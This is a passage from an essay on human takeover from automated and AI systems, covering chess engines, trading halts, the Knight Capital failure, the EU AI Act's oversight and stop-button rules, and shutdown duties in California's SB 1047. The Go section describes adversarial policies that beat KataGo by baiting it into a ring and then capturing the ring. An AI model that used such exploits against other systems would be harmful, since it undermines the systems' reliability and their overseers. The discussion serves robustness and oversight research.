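People can also learn to play more like the machine before they need to take over. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that correspond to plans in chess. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then tried to teach these patterns to four grandmasters, all rated above 2600.

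Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each stage had only 12 to 16 puzzles per person, and the combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

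In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it provoked an enemy pawn to advance, then retreated the bishop to a second square. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the second square, which looks like the same plan with a move saved. But in one continuation AlphaZero sacrifices its queen, which works only because the pawn's advance has weakened the enemy king. Someone who took over halfway through would have to realize that the plan depended on this small, apparently pointless detail.

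The study had no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the puzzles, and several mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The results support teaching operators about an optimizer's methods in advance, but give little reason to expect anyone to work out those methods during an emergency.

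Evidence from Go is consistent with this. Keren cites a large analysis of professional Go, which found that players made better and more original decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The players had years to study those programs.

Language models could speed up the teaching by explaining engine moves in words, but so far they do this badly. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked models for ideas to explain why one move was better than another, and tested whether the ideas held in new positions. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when simply asked, and 29.6% with a method that first builds a collection of general chess ideas and then picks those that fit the position.

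Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new one 60% of the time, but the margin of error includes an even split. Even a good explanation of this kind may not match how the engine evaluated the position. It could help an operator understand why a state is good but omit the optimizer's planned next steps.

### A flaw that beginners can understand

Superhuman programs can also make mistakes that people would not. In Go, players place stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole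 ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

The weakness was still there two years later, when *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, but a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker against each other reduced the final attacker's win rate to 42%. A program with a different kind of neural network lost 78% of its games. In all these games, the defending program examined up to 65,536 positions before each move.

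People can carry out several of the newer attacks by hand, though not always against a program at full strength. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that in March 2024 Kellin Pelrine beat a KataGo network that had trained against the attack, but the network was hardly searching ahead. Some attacks are hard for people to learn because they require more precision as the program searches more deeply. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such attacks among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

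This is probably the best evidence from games in favour of human fallback. Tseng and colleagues write that people can easily teach novices to defend against the original attack. A novice who knew the defence could therefore watch a superhuman program, notice the ring forming, and make the few moves needed to save it. The program could then resume, so the novice would not need to know how to play the rest of the game.

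But a computer search had to find the weakness first, and by then these programs had been beating professionals for years. Knowing about one flaw does not help a supervisor recognize the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. They expect robustness to be even harder outside the small, well-defined world of Go.

### What chess lacks

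The rules of chess never change and both players can see the whole board, so someone who takes over a game has almost all the information they need, and it hardly matters how the position arose. Maia's mistakes were poor choices of move, made with complete information about the position. At Torrance, wear that operators could not see had changed how the unit behaved. Operators may have to work out what state a plant is in as well as what to do, so the chess experiment leaves out a large part of their task.

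Chess also has no ordinary state for the engine to return to. The controller at Yokkaichi had to hold a level that operators had chosen, but an engine chooses moves only to win, and nothing makes it keep the position familiar unless its designers build that in.

A chess player cannot avoid losing by stopping the game, because resigning and running out of time both count as losses. The closest option to a safe state is a draw by repetition, in which the same position occurs three times. Players in the queen-for-knight contest found that Leela would usually allow this while it was far behind, so they could give up their chance of winning to avoid losing. Operators of a plant with a reliable shutdown have a similar choice, but they do not need an opponent's cooperation. They can give up a day's production instead of having to run the plant from the state the optimizer left it in.

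## Trading halts: pausing algorithms without taking over from them

When prices move too fast, stock exchanges halt trading. People decide what they now want to buy or sell, and the market reopens. The skill and the inherited state matter much less in this kind of fallback, because nobody has to take over the trading programs' work by hand.

### Three kinds of halt

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading for a set time when prices move beyond a set limit. The US market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

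Single-stock halts follow a rule called limit up-limit down. Exchanges may not trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most others, and wider for many shares near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange must pause trading in it, according to *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. The pause lasts at least five minutes and applies on every exchange.

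An exchange can also pause one of its own products while other markets keep trading. CME Group, which runs futures markets in Chicago, has software that does this for a few seconds at a time.

After a longer halt, a market usually reopens with an auction, which gathers orders for a while and then trades as many shares as possible at a single price. Suppose buyers want 100 shares at up to $50, 200 at up to $49 and 300 at up to $48. Sellers offer 150 shares at $47 or more, 200 at $48 or more and 250 at $49 or more. At $48, buyers want 600 shares and sellers offer 350, so 350 can trade. Only 300 could trade at $49, and only 150 at $47, so the auction price is $48. In continuous trading, by contrast, a panicked seller has to accept whatever the few buyers present at that moment will pay.

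Auctions work less well when fewer people take part, which is a problem at night. US exchanges plan to extend the price bands to overnight trading, between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., from 6 December 2026. The overnight bands will be much wider, generally 20%, and reaching one will not trigger an automatic pause. An exchange will still be able to halt a share, which will then stay halted until the overnight session ends. The SEC approved this partly because more buyers and sellers are likely to be present later. The daytime bands will not change, because the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust them. Exchanges are still changing their rules for reopening, and a list from the SEC (2026) includes a November filing by the exchange IEX about resuming trading after a 20% fall.

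### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Much of their account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500.

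| Time (p.m.) | What happened in E-mini futures |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% as high-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
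| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |

The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This would normally limit its effect on the market, because it would sell slowly when few people were trading. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume was high although few people wanted to own the contracts, so the program sold faster. The value of orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of its level that morning.

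CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini when automatic sell orders could set off a chain of further price falls. During one such pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) notes that this pause came exactly when the contract reached its low for the day.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier, some at a cent or less. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which fell by about 9% at most. In June the SEC approved the first single-stock breakers, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as five-minute halts for any share whose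 price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Whether the pause caused the recovery

The timing suggests that the pause helped, and so does the fund company's continued selling. Its program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so while the price was rising, so the price could recover without anyone switching off the program. The recovery required more buyers, and the regulators' staff found that interest in buying increased during the five-second pause.

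CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, but it was praising its own software. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

A recovery after a pause is weak evidence by itself, because the software acts only after an extreme fall. If many such falls are overreactions, prices will often recover with or without a pause. On 24 August 2015, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell to 7.8% below its previous close by 9:35 a.m. and was back above its opening price by 9:40, without a market-wide halt. But exchanges had paused trading in many individual shares and funds that morning, so this comparison is imperfect too. I think the 2010 pause probably helped, because buy orders had almost disappeared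 and came back during it, but nobody can say how far the price would have fallen otherwise.

The five-second pause gave people barely enough time to read a screen, so most of the orders that arrived during it presumably came from programs. The best-known success of a trading halt is therefore poor evidence that people use halts to reassess.

CME's halt during the 2010 flash crash shows that a halt can work without a diagnosis. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US advisers to small investors mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" for the crash. But *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders had not caused it and had traded much as they did on the three days before. CME's software could stop trading without identifying the cause. An operator who has to take over a plant usually needs to work out what went wrong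 before long.

### More than a thousand halts in one morning

Halts can also make it harder to work out what assets are worth. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and investors trade the fund itself on an exchange. Traders keep its price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can do this only if they know what the holdings are worth and can trade them.

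The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days. On 24 August 2015, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, five minutes after the official opening, according to an SEC research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Selling was heavy, and orders within 19 cents of the best prices for exchange-traded products, most of which are funds, had shrunk by more than 90% from their usual level. Some products traded far below the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, acknowledged in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

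The falls triggered 1,278 single-stock halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each (InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Pausing a fund stops people from selling it too cheaply, but it also stops the traders who would have pushed its price back up. Each halt may have been reasonable by itself, but a trader who wanted to buy a fund and sell its holdings needed both to be open at the same time.

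The market-wide breaker failed to trigger because its measurement was out of date. The official S&P 500 uses prices from each share's main exchange, so shares that had not yet opened in New York still counted at Friday's closing price. The index showed a fall of 5.2% at most, but the holdings of the fund that tracks it, priced from actual trades, had fallen by 8%, past the 7% limit. The carbon monoxide sensors at the Torrance refinery similarly gave a misleading reading in the conditions where they were needed.

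### When a halt gives people a reason to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it fell 5% about 13 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night. It said the breaker had not been the main cause of the falls, but some investors had traded early as the limit approached, which sped up the fall.

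People who expect a halt want to sell before it, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. Normally an optimist can sell a little whenever prices fall, to avoid owing more than the shares are worth. Nobody can sell during a halt, so the optimists have to pay off their loans before it starts. They do this by selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at their own, lower valuation.

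Suppose optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and the two groups are about equally rich. The share would then trade at around $95. If a halt would force the price down to $90, a likely halt pushes the price below $95 beforehand, even without bad news. That fall makes the halt more likely. In the model, the circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that they reach the limit that triggers a halt.

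This effect is difficult to detect in real prices because any price is more likely to reach a limit when it is already close to it. For example, if prices move at random with a standard deviation of 3% over the rest of the day, the chance of touching a limit is about 32% from 3 percentage points away and about 74% from 1 point away. More frequent halts when prices are near the limit therefore do not by themselves show a magnet effect. Researchers need to compare the market with what would have happened without the breaker, which nobody can observe directly.

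The American breaker gives some evidence against a strong magnet effect. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, each time after the index had fallen 7%. On 16 March the index passed that limit as soon as the market opened, so people had no time to rush toward it during regular trading. The fall did not reach 13% on any of the four days, although the index closed down about 12% on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped to design or run the system, so that conclusion deserves some caution.

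Differences in design may help explain the two countries' different experiences. In the basic version of the model, a halt lasts until the end of trading, as it did at China's second limit, which was only two percentage points beyond the first. The second American limit is six points beyond the first and stops trading for just 15 minutes. Investors in China therefore had a much stronger reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt. But Shanghai shares fell by roughly another 12% between the suspension of the breaker and the end of January, so many people evidently wanted to sell even without it.

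### Pausing the programs but not the people

South Korea's sidecar rule is closer to pausing an AI system, because it stops certain programs while people keep trading. On the main KOSPI market, it applies when index futures move by 5% for at least a minute. It then blocks investors' programs from placing orders in the direction of the move for five minutes, while ordinary orders and futures trading continue (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*).

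By late September 2026, the rule had taken effect 49 times that year on KOSPI and 32 times on the smaller KOSDAQ market, compared with 26 and 19 times in 2008, during the financial crisis (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*).

On 28 July, shares opened sharply lower and sidecars stopped program selling on both markets. KOSPI kept falling, and its 8% loss triggered a full circuit breaker. This halts trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026)). The same sequence occurred the next day, and again on KOSDAQ on 15 October. KOSDAQ closed sharply lower that day but had regained more than 5% by the following afternoon, when a sidecar stopped programs from buying (The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026)). On 6 November, KOSPI fell more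 than 8% by 9:03 a.m. and the exchange used a full circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

Critics told Lee that orders pile up during a sidecar and flood the market afterwards, and that investors may rush to trade as the limit approaches. Both claims are plausible, but the article offers no measurements. There were at least 81 sidecars and about ten full halts, so most sidecars evidently did not end in a full halt, though many may have followed price rises. A simpler explanation for the failures is that when bad news makes people want to sell, pausing the programs does not stop them. A sidecar helps only when the programs are the problem, and Im points out that the rule cannot easily separate the two cases.

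The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and abandoned them in 1999. It now stops everyone or no one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they may not stop a single firm whose software has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on orders it sent in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

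Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers later moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 they installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for something else. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

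When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly find the source of the problem. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

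They then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. Among other things, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a faulty update, and the staff at Yokkaichi planned to do the same if their new model failed. At Knight it made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the reused switch, which now activated Power Peg on all eight servers.

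Knight could have stopped this damage by disconnecting the program from the market, without first understanding the fault. The SEC found that staff had no procedures for when to disconnect it. Disconnecting would probably also have cost less, because a broker that disconnects loses some business and annoys its customers, while Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute by continuing to trade.

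### Checks before an order leaves the firm

An SEC rule adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, already required brokers to have automatic checks that would have limited the loss. Brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. They must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

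These checks can stop a fault before it affects anyone else. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales came to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $150 million a minute. They accumulated in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million. At that pace they would have passed the limit in less than a second, so a working automatic block could have prevented almost all of the damage. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

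The position of a check also matters. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the faulty program, but too few on the orders it sent out. A simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have revealed the fault almost at once. For an AI agent, checking each payment or command just before it takes effect is likely to catch more than checking the instructions the agent received.

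But having a rule doesn't guarantee that a firm's controls work. Knight had reviewed its own compliance and concluded that it met the requirements. Its chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. An earlier accident, which showed that a fallback drill can itself cause trading losses, should have prompted a wider review. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery plans over a weekend, and on Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to set prices. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight fixed only that problem.

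### What a pause of AI agents would need

Pausing suits share trading because traders keep their holdings during a halt. Someone who owns 100 shares at 9:35 still owns them at 9:50, even if they are worth less. Some AI agents' work can be paused just as safely, such as writing a report. But if an agent is paused after cancelling a customer's old insurance policy and before buying the new one, the customer is left uninsured. Designers could require the agent to complete or undo such steps before it pauses, though an agent that nobody trusts may not be the right one to do this. Physical processes are even harder to pause safely, since a refinery unit can become more dangerous after it stops.

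Markets can also be stopped centrally, because all exchange trades go through a small number of exchanges and market-wide rules bind them all. Even so, shares kept falling on 6 May 2010 while CME had paused trading in the futures. A company could stop all the copies of its agents that run on its own computers at once, but not the copies that other people run on theirs. A government order to withdraw a model would have the same limit.

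Pausing a system works only if the people who depend on it can tolerate the delay. Fifteen minutes without trading is an inconvenience for most investors, but it can be serious for someone who has to sell to repay a loan. An AI agent that answers emergency calls could not stop for that long unless people were ready to take the calls.

I think the most important difference is what happens during the pause. A market can recover because the pause gives other buyers, with their own money and opinions, time to come in. If 1,000 copies of one model all make the same mistake, a 15-minute pause brings in no different opinions, and the copies would resume with the same mistake unless somebody had changed something. People would have to find the fault, correct the instructions or hand the work to a different system, and the pause would have to last as long as that took. The fallback would then again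 depend on having enough skilled people, as trading halts mostly do not.

A pause also needs a trigger. Exchanges can use a price, which is public and changes within moments, and even that failed in August 2015. No single number can serve as the trigger for AI agents. A company could limit how much its agents spend, how many files they delete or how many messages they send in an hour. Such limits would catch a fault like Knight's, in which software does far too much of something, but would miss an agent that did the wrong thing at a normal pace.

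Restarting agents would also need care. If they all resume at once, they may overload the systems they share, as critics say Korean orders do after a sidecar. Some of their plans will also be out of date. Markets use an auction to clear the backlog of orders. A company could restart a few agents at a time and make each one check whether its task still needs doing.

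## The EU's stop-button rule and other legal duties of human oversight

Exchange rules fix in advance when trading stops and for how long. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a much more general rule on human oversight because it has to cover systems as different as exam-marking software and the controls of a water main. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article's provisions include a stop button. The article does not apply yet, because the EU postponed it in July 2026, a few days before it was due to take effect.

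### What Article 14 requires

Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

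| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What it contributes to a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Noticing in time, and some of the skill |
| (b) | Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output | Noticing in time |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | A current picture |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Freedom to step in |
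| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state | A safe stop |

Nothing in the list requires that enough people be available when the AI stops, or that people be able to run the process in the state the AI leaves it.

Clause (a) requires that overseers be able to address an anomaly as well as detect it, so a good manual alone does not satisfy it. But the clause sets no time limit, and at Knight Capital noticing the problem was not enough.

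Clause (b) is the weakest, because awareness alone will not keep an operator attentive beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The clause also puts particular emphasis on systems that offer information or recommendations, so it suits a doctor looking at an AI's marks on a screen better than an operator watching a controller that moves the valves itself.

Under clause (c), providers may take account of the interpretation tools available. Such tools might show an operator what a controller is doing without enabling the operator to continue its work. Even grandmasters often failed to apply AlphaZero's ideas after seeing its calculations.

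Clause (d) would have supported the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask if they could stop the AI. It covers the decision not to use the system "in any particular situation", so an overseer does not have to prove a fault first. Its power to reverse an output is less useful in a plant, where operators cannot undo an hour of overheating the way a bank can reverse a refused loan.

The stop button in clause (e) must bring the AI system to a halt in a safe state, but the clause leaves unclear whether the physical process the system controls must also be safe. When software that scores loan applications stops, nothing more happens, but a plant's controller can be safely off while the reactor it was cooling heats up. A sensible regulator would read the clause to include the reactor, since Article 14 aims to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could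 still argue that software which shuts down cleanly has met the wording. Even on the wider reading, the clause requires only a stop. Article 14 does not define a safe state, though the two refinery explosions showed how much engineering one can need.

The article sets a minimum number of people only for remote identification, for example by face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The article sets no minimum number of people for taking over a water supply from an AI system.

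Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before sale against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, and the tests must cover the oversight requirements (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A provider could do this by pressing the stop button in a laboratory. The Act does not require anyone to press it at the customer's site and run the process by hand for a shift, or to repeat the exercise after the AI has worked well for four years.

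### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not list the skills this involves. Someone may be competent to watch and stop a distillation column without being able to run it. Deployers also remain free to organize their own staff, so one qualified person for forty systems might satisfy the rule, even if all forty could fail together.

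If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use without undue delay. This duty to suspend makes the AI Act depend heavily on human fallback. A waterworks that suspends its AI still has to supply water, but the Act does not require it to show beforehand that it can do so without the AI. Managers who doubt that their staff could cope without the AI also have a motive to decide that it presents no risk.

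Other EU law partly fills this gap. A 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities (organizations that provide essential services) requires many of them to prepare to recover from incidents and consider business continuity. A utility could hardly do that properly without considering the loss of its main control software. But the directive has no specific test of whether staff can work without AI.

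The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the AI Act's broader training duty. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation kept the stricter competence rule for people who oversee high-risk systems.

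### Which optimizers count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include safety components in critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as certain digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These components are listed because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale, according to DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text. Chemical plants and refineries are not on the list, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would come under Article 14 only as part of a regulated product, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment.

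Whether an optimizer is a safety component depends on two new paragraphs. One excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimization. The other includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and it takes priority. An optimizer bought purely to save steam should therefore still count as a safety component if it holds a reactor so close to a limit that a fault could hurt someone. The owner's best counterargument would be that the plant's separate safety system would prevent the harm.

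The Commission's draft examples tend to favour the owner. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and the authorities have designated the organization using it as a critical entity. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, AI that adjusts traffic lights and an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network are both high-risk. AI that forecasts demand to optimize an electricity grid is not, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

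Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. The draft lists AI that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check. It also leaves out systems that forecast grid imbalances because their link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability.

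Several exclusions rest on the claim that the infrastructure works without the AI. The draft makes this claim about a platform that analyses traffic flow and a tool that predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance. The claim is probably true when a city installs them. Ten years later, it may be false even if the AI hasn't changed, because the people who used to plan without the software may have left. The exemption from the oversight rule thus assumes a working human fallback, but the rule doesn't require the exempt organization to maintain one.

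The product route has exceptions too. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the EU plans to add matching requirements to those laws. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add equivalent rules to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Among the systems in earlier sections, the colonoscopy AI is probably the clearest candidate for Article 14, as a medical device. It is also one of the easiest to do without, because the doctor already operates the camera.

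### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, in a separate chapter. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems built on a model, but not to the model itself. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as protecting a gas network, takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to build in a stop button.

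An AI agent that writes software or pays invoices therefore falls outside Article 14, however capable it is, unless its use is on the list. Regulating by use makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, but it works less well for a fault shared by every copy of a model. A thousand agents could delete their users' files on the same afternoon even if none had a listed use.

### A later start, and exemptions for older systems

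Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can sell more of the same type and model under the same exemption. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private utility could install an AI safety component in November 2027 and use it for twenty years without Article 14 applying, if nobody redesigned it. Companies will probably argue about whether retraining a learned controller counts as a redesign.

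Exempting old equipment is normal in product law, and rebuilding it can be expensive. Unfortunately, many of the systems that have run longest will be exempt, and their operators have had the most time to lose the skills they would need to take over.

### The missing standard

The Act leaves most of the detail to a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following the standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

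In December 2025, AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, offered interim advice and pointed to a draft standard that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together (AESIA, 2025). In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (VDE, 2026), from a German engineering association, still described that standard as forthcoming. By August, DIN, the German standards body, had published a separate draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026). DIN took public comments until 7 October.

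The draft's headings cover several things that Article 14 leaves out: the time people have to react, overload, testing for over-reliance, and what to do when a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The last is important because the Act's own list reads as if someone always could. Another clause covers the transition to a safe state, in about a page at most. No heading covers running the process by hand afterwards. That may be too much to expect, since DIN describes the document as mainly for organizations that supply AI systems and not specific to any sector, and a supplier cannot know how many people will be on a customer's night shift.

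Official guidance is also late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the final version is planned for the end of the year. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that more guidelines will follow to help companies comply. The Digital Omnibus added Article 26, on deployers' duties, to the subjects these guidelines must cover.

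### Emergency stops on machines

Engineers who build machines have much more precise rules for stopping them. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

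An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. Category 1 is safer for a heavy roller, because its motor could brake it in seconds, while cutting the power may leave it spinning for a minute.

Article 14 does not distinguish between category 0 and category 1 stops, and the choice between them is harder for AI. Disconnecting a controller from its valves resembles category 0. Letting it bring the process to a safe state before disconnecting it resembles category 1, which would usually be gentler at a refinery. But category 1 relies on the machine to carry out its own stop. That is reasonable when a sleeve has caught in the rollers, because the motor still works, but much less so when people are stopping an AI because they no longer trust it. A controlled stop would then need a separate controller with its own access to the valves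 and sensors, or people who know how to shut the process down safely.

Under ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, an emergency stop must supplement guards and other protection, not replace them. European machinery law has the same rule. It also requires the device to stop the "hazardous process" as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The phrase "hazardous process" avoids the ambiguity in clause (e) because it refers to the process and not just to whatever controls it. The requirement to avoid additional risks would also make a designer consider what else happens when the machine stops, which was handled wrongly in the shutdown procedure at Superior.

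Article 14 comes close to the same principle by directing oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider that cites its stop button to defend a dangerous design would be relying on oversight to control risks that the design should have reduced first.

### Shutdown duties in California and Montana

California's legislature tried to regulate the models themselves. Its bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown and be able to carry one out promptly, halting the training and every copy or derivative under its control. The duty would not have covered copies that other people ran on their own computers.

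Because stopping a model can cause harm, the bill would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This duty addressed the right problem but fell on a company with little means of solving it, since a developer may not know which hospitals and waterworks depend on its model, or how long each could manage without it. The bill's shutdown clause did not require those customers to prepare.

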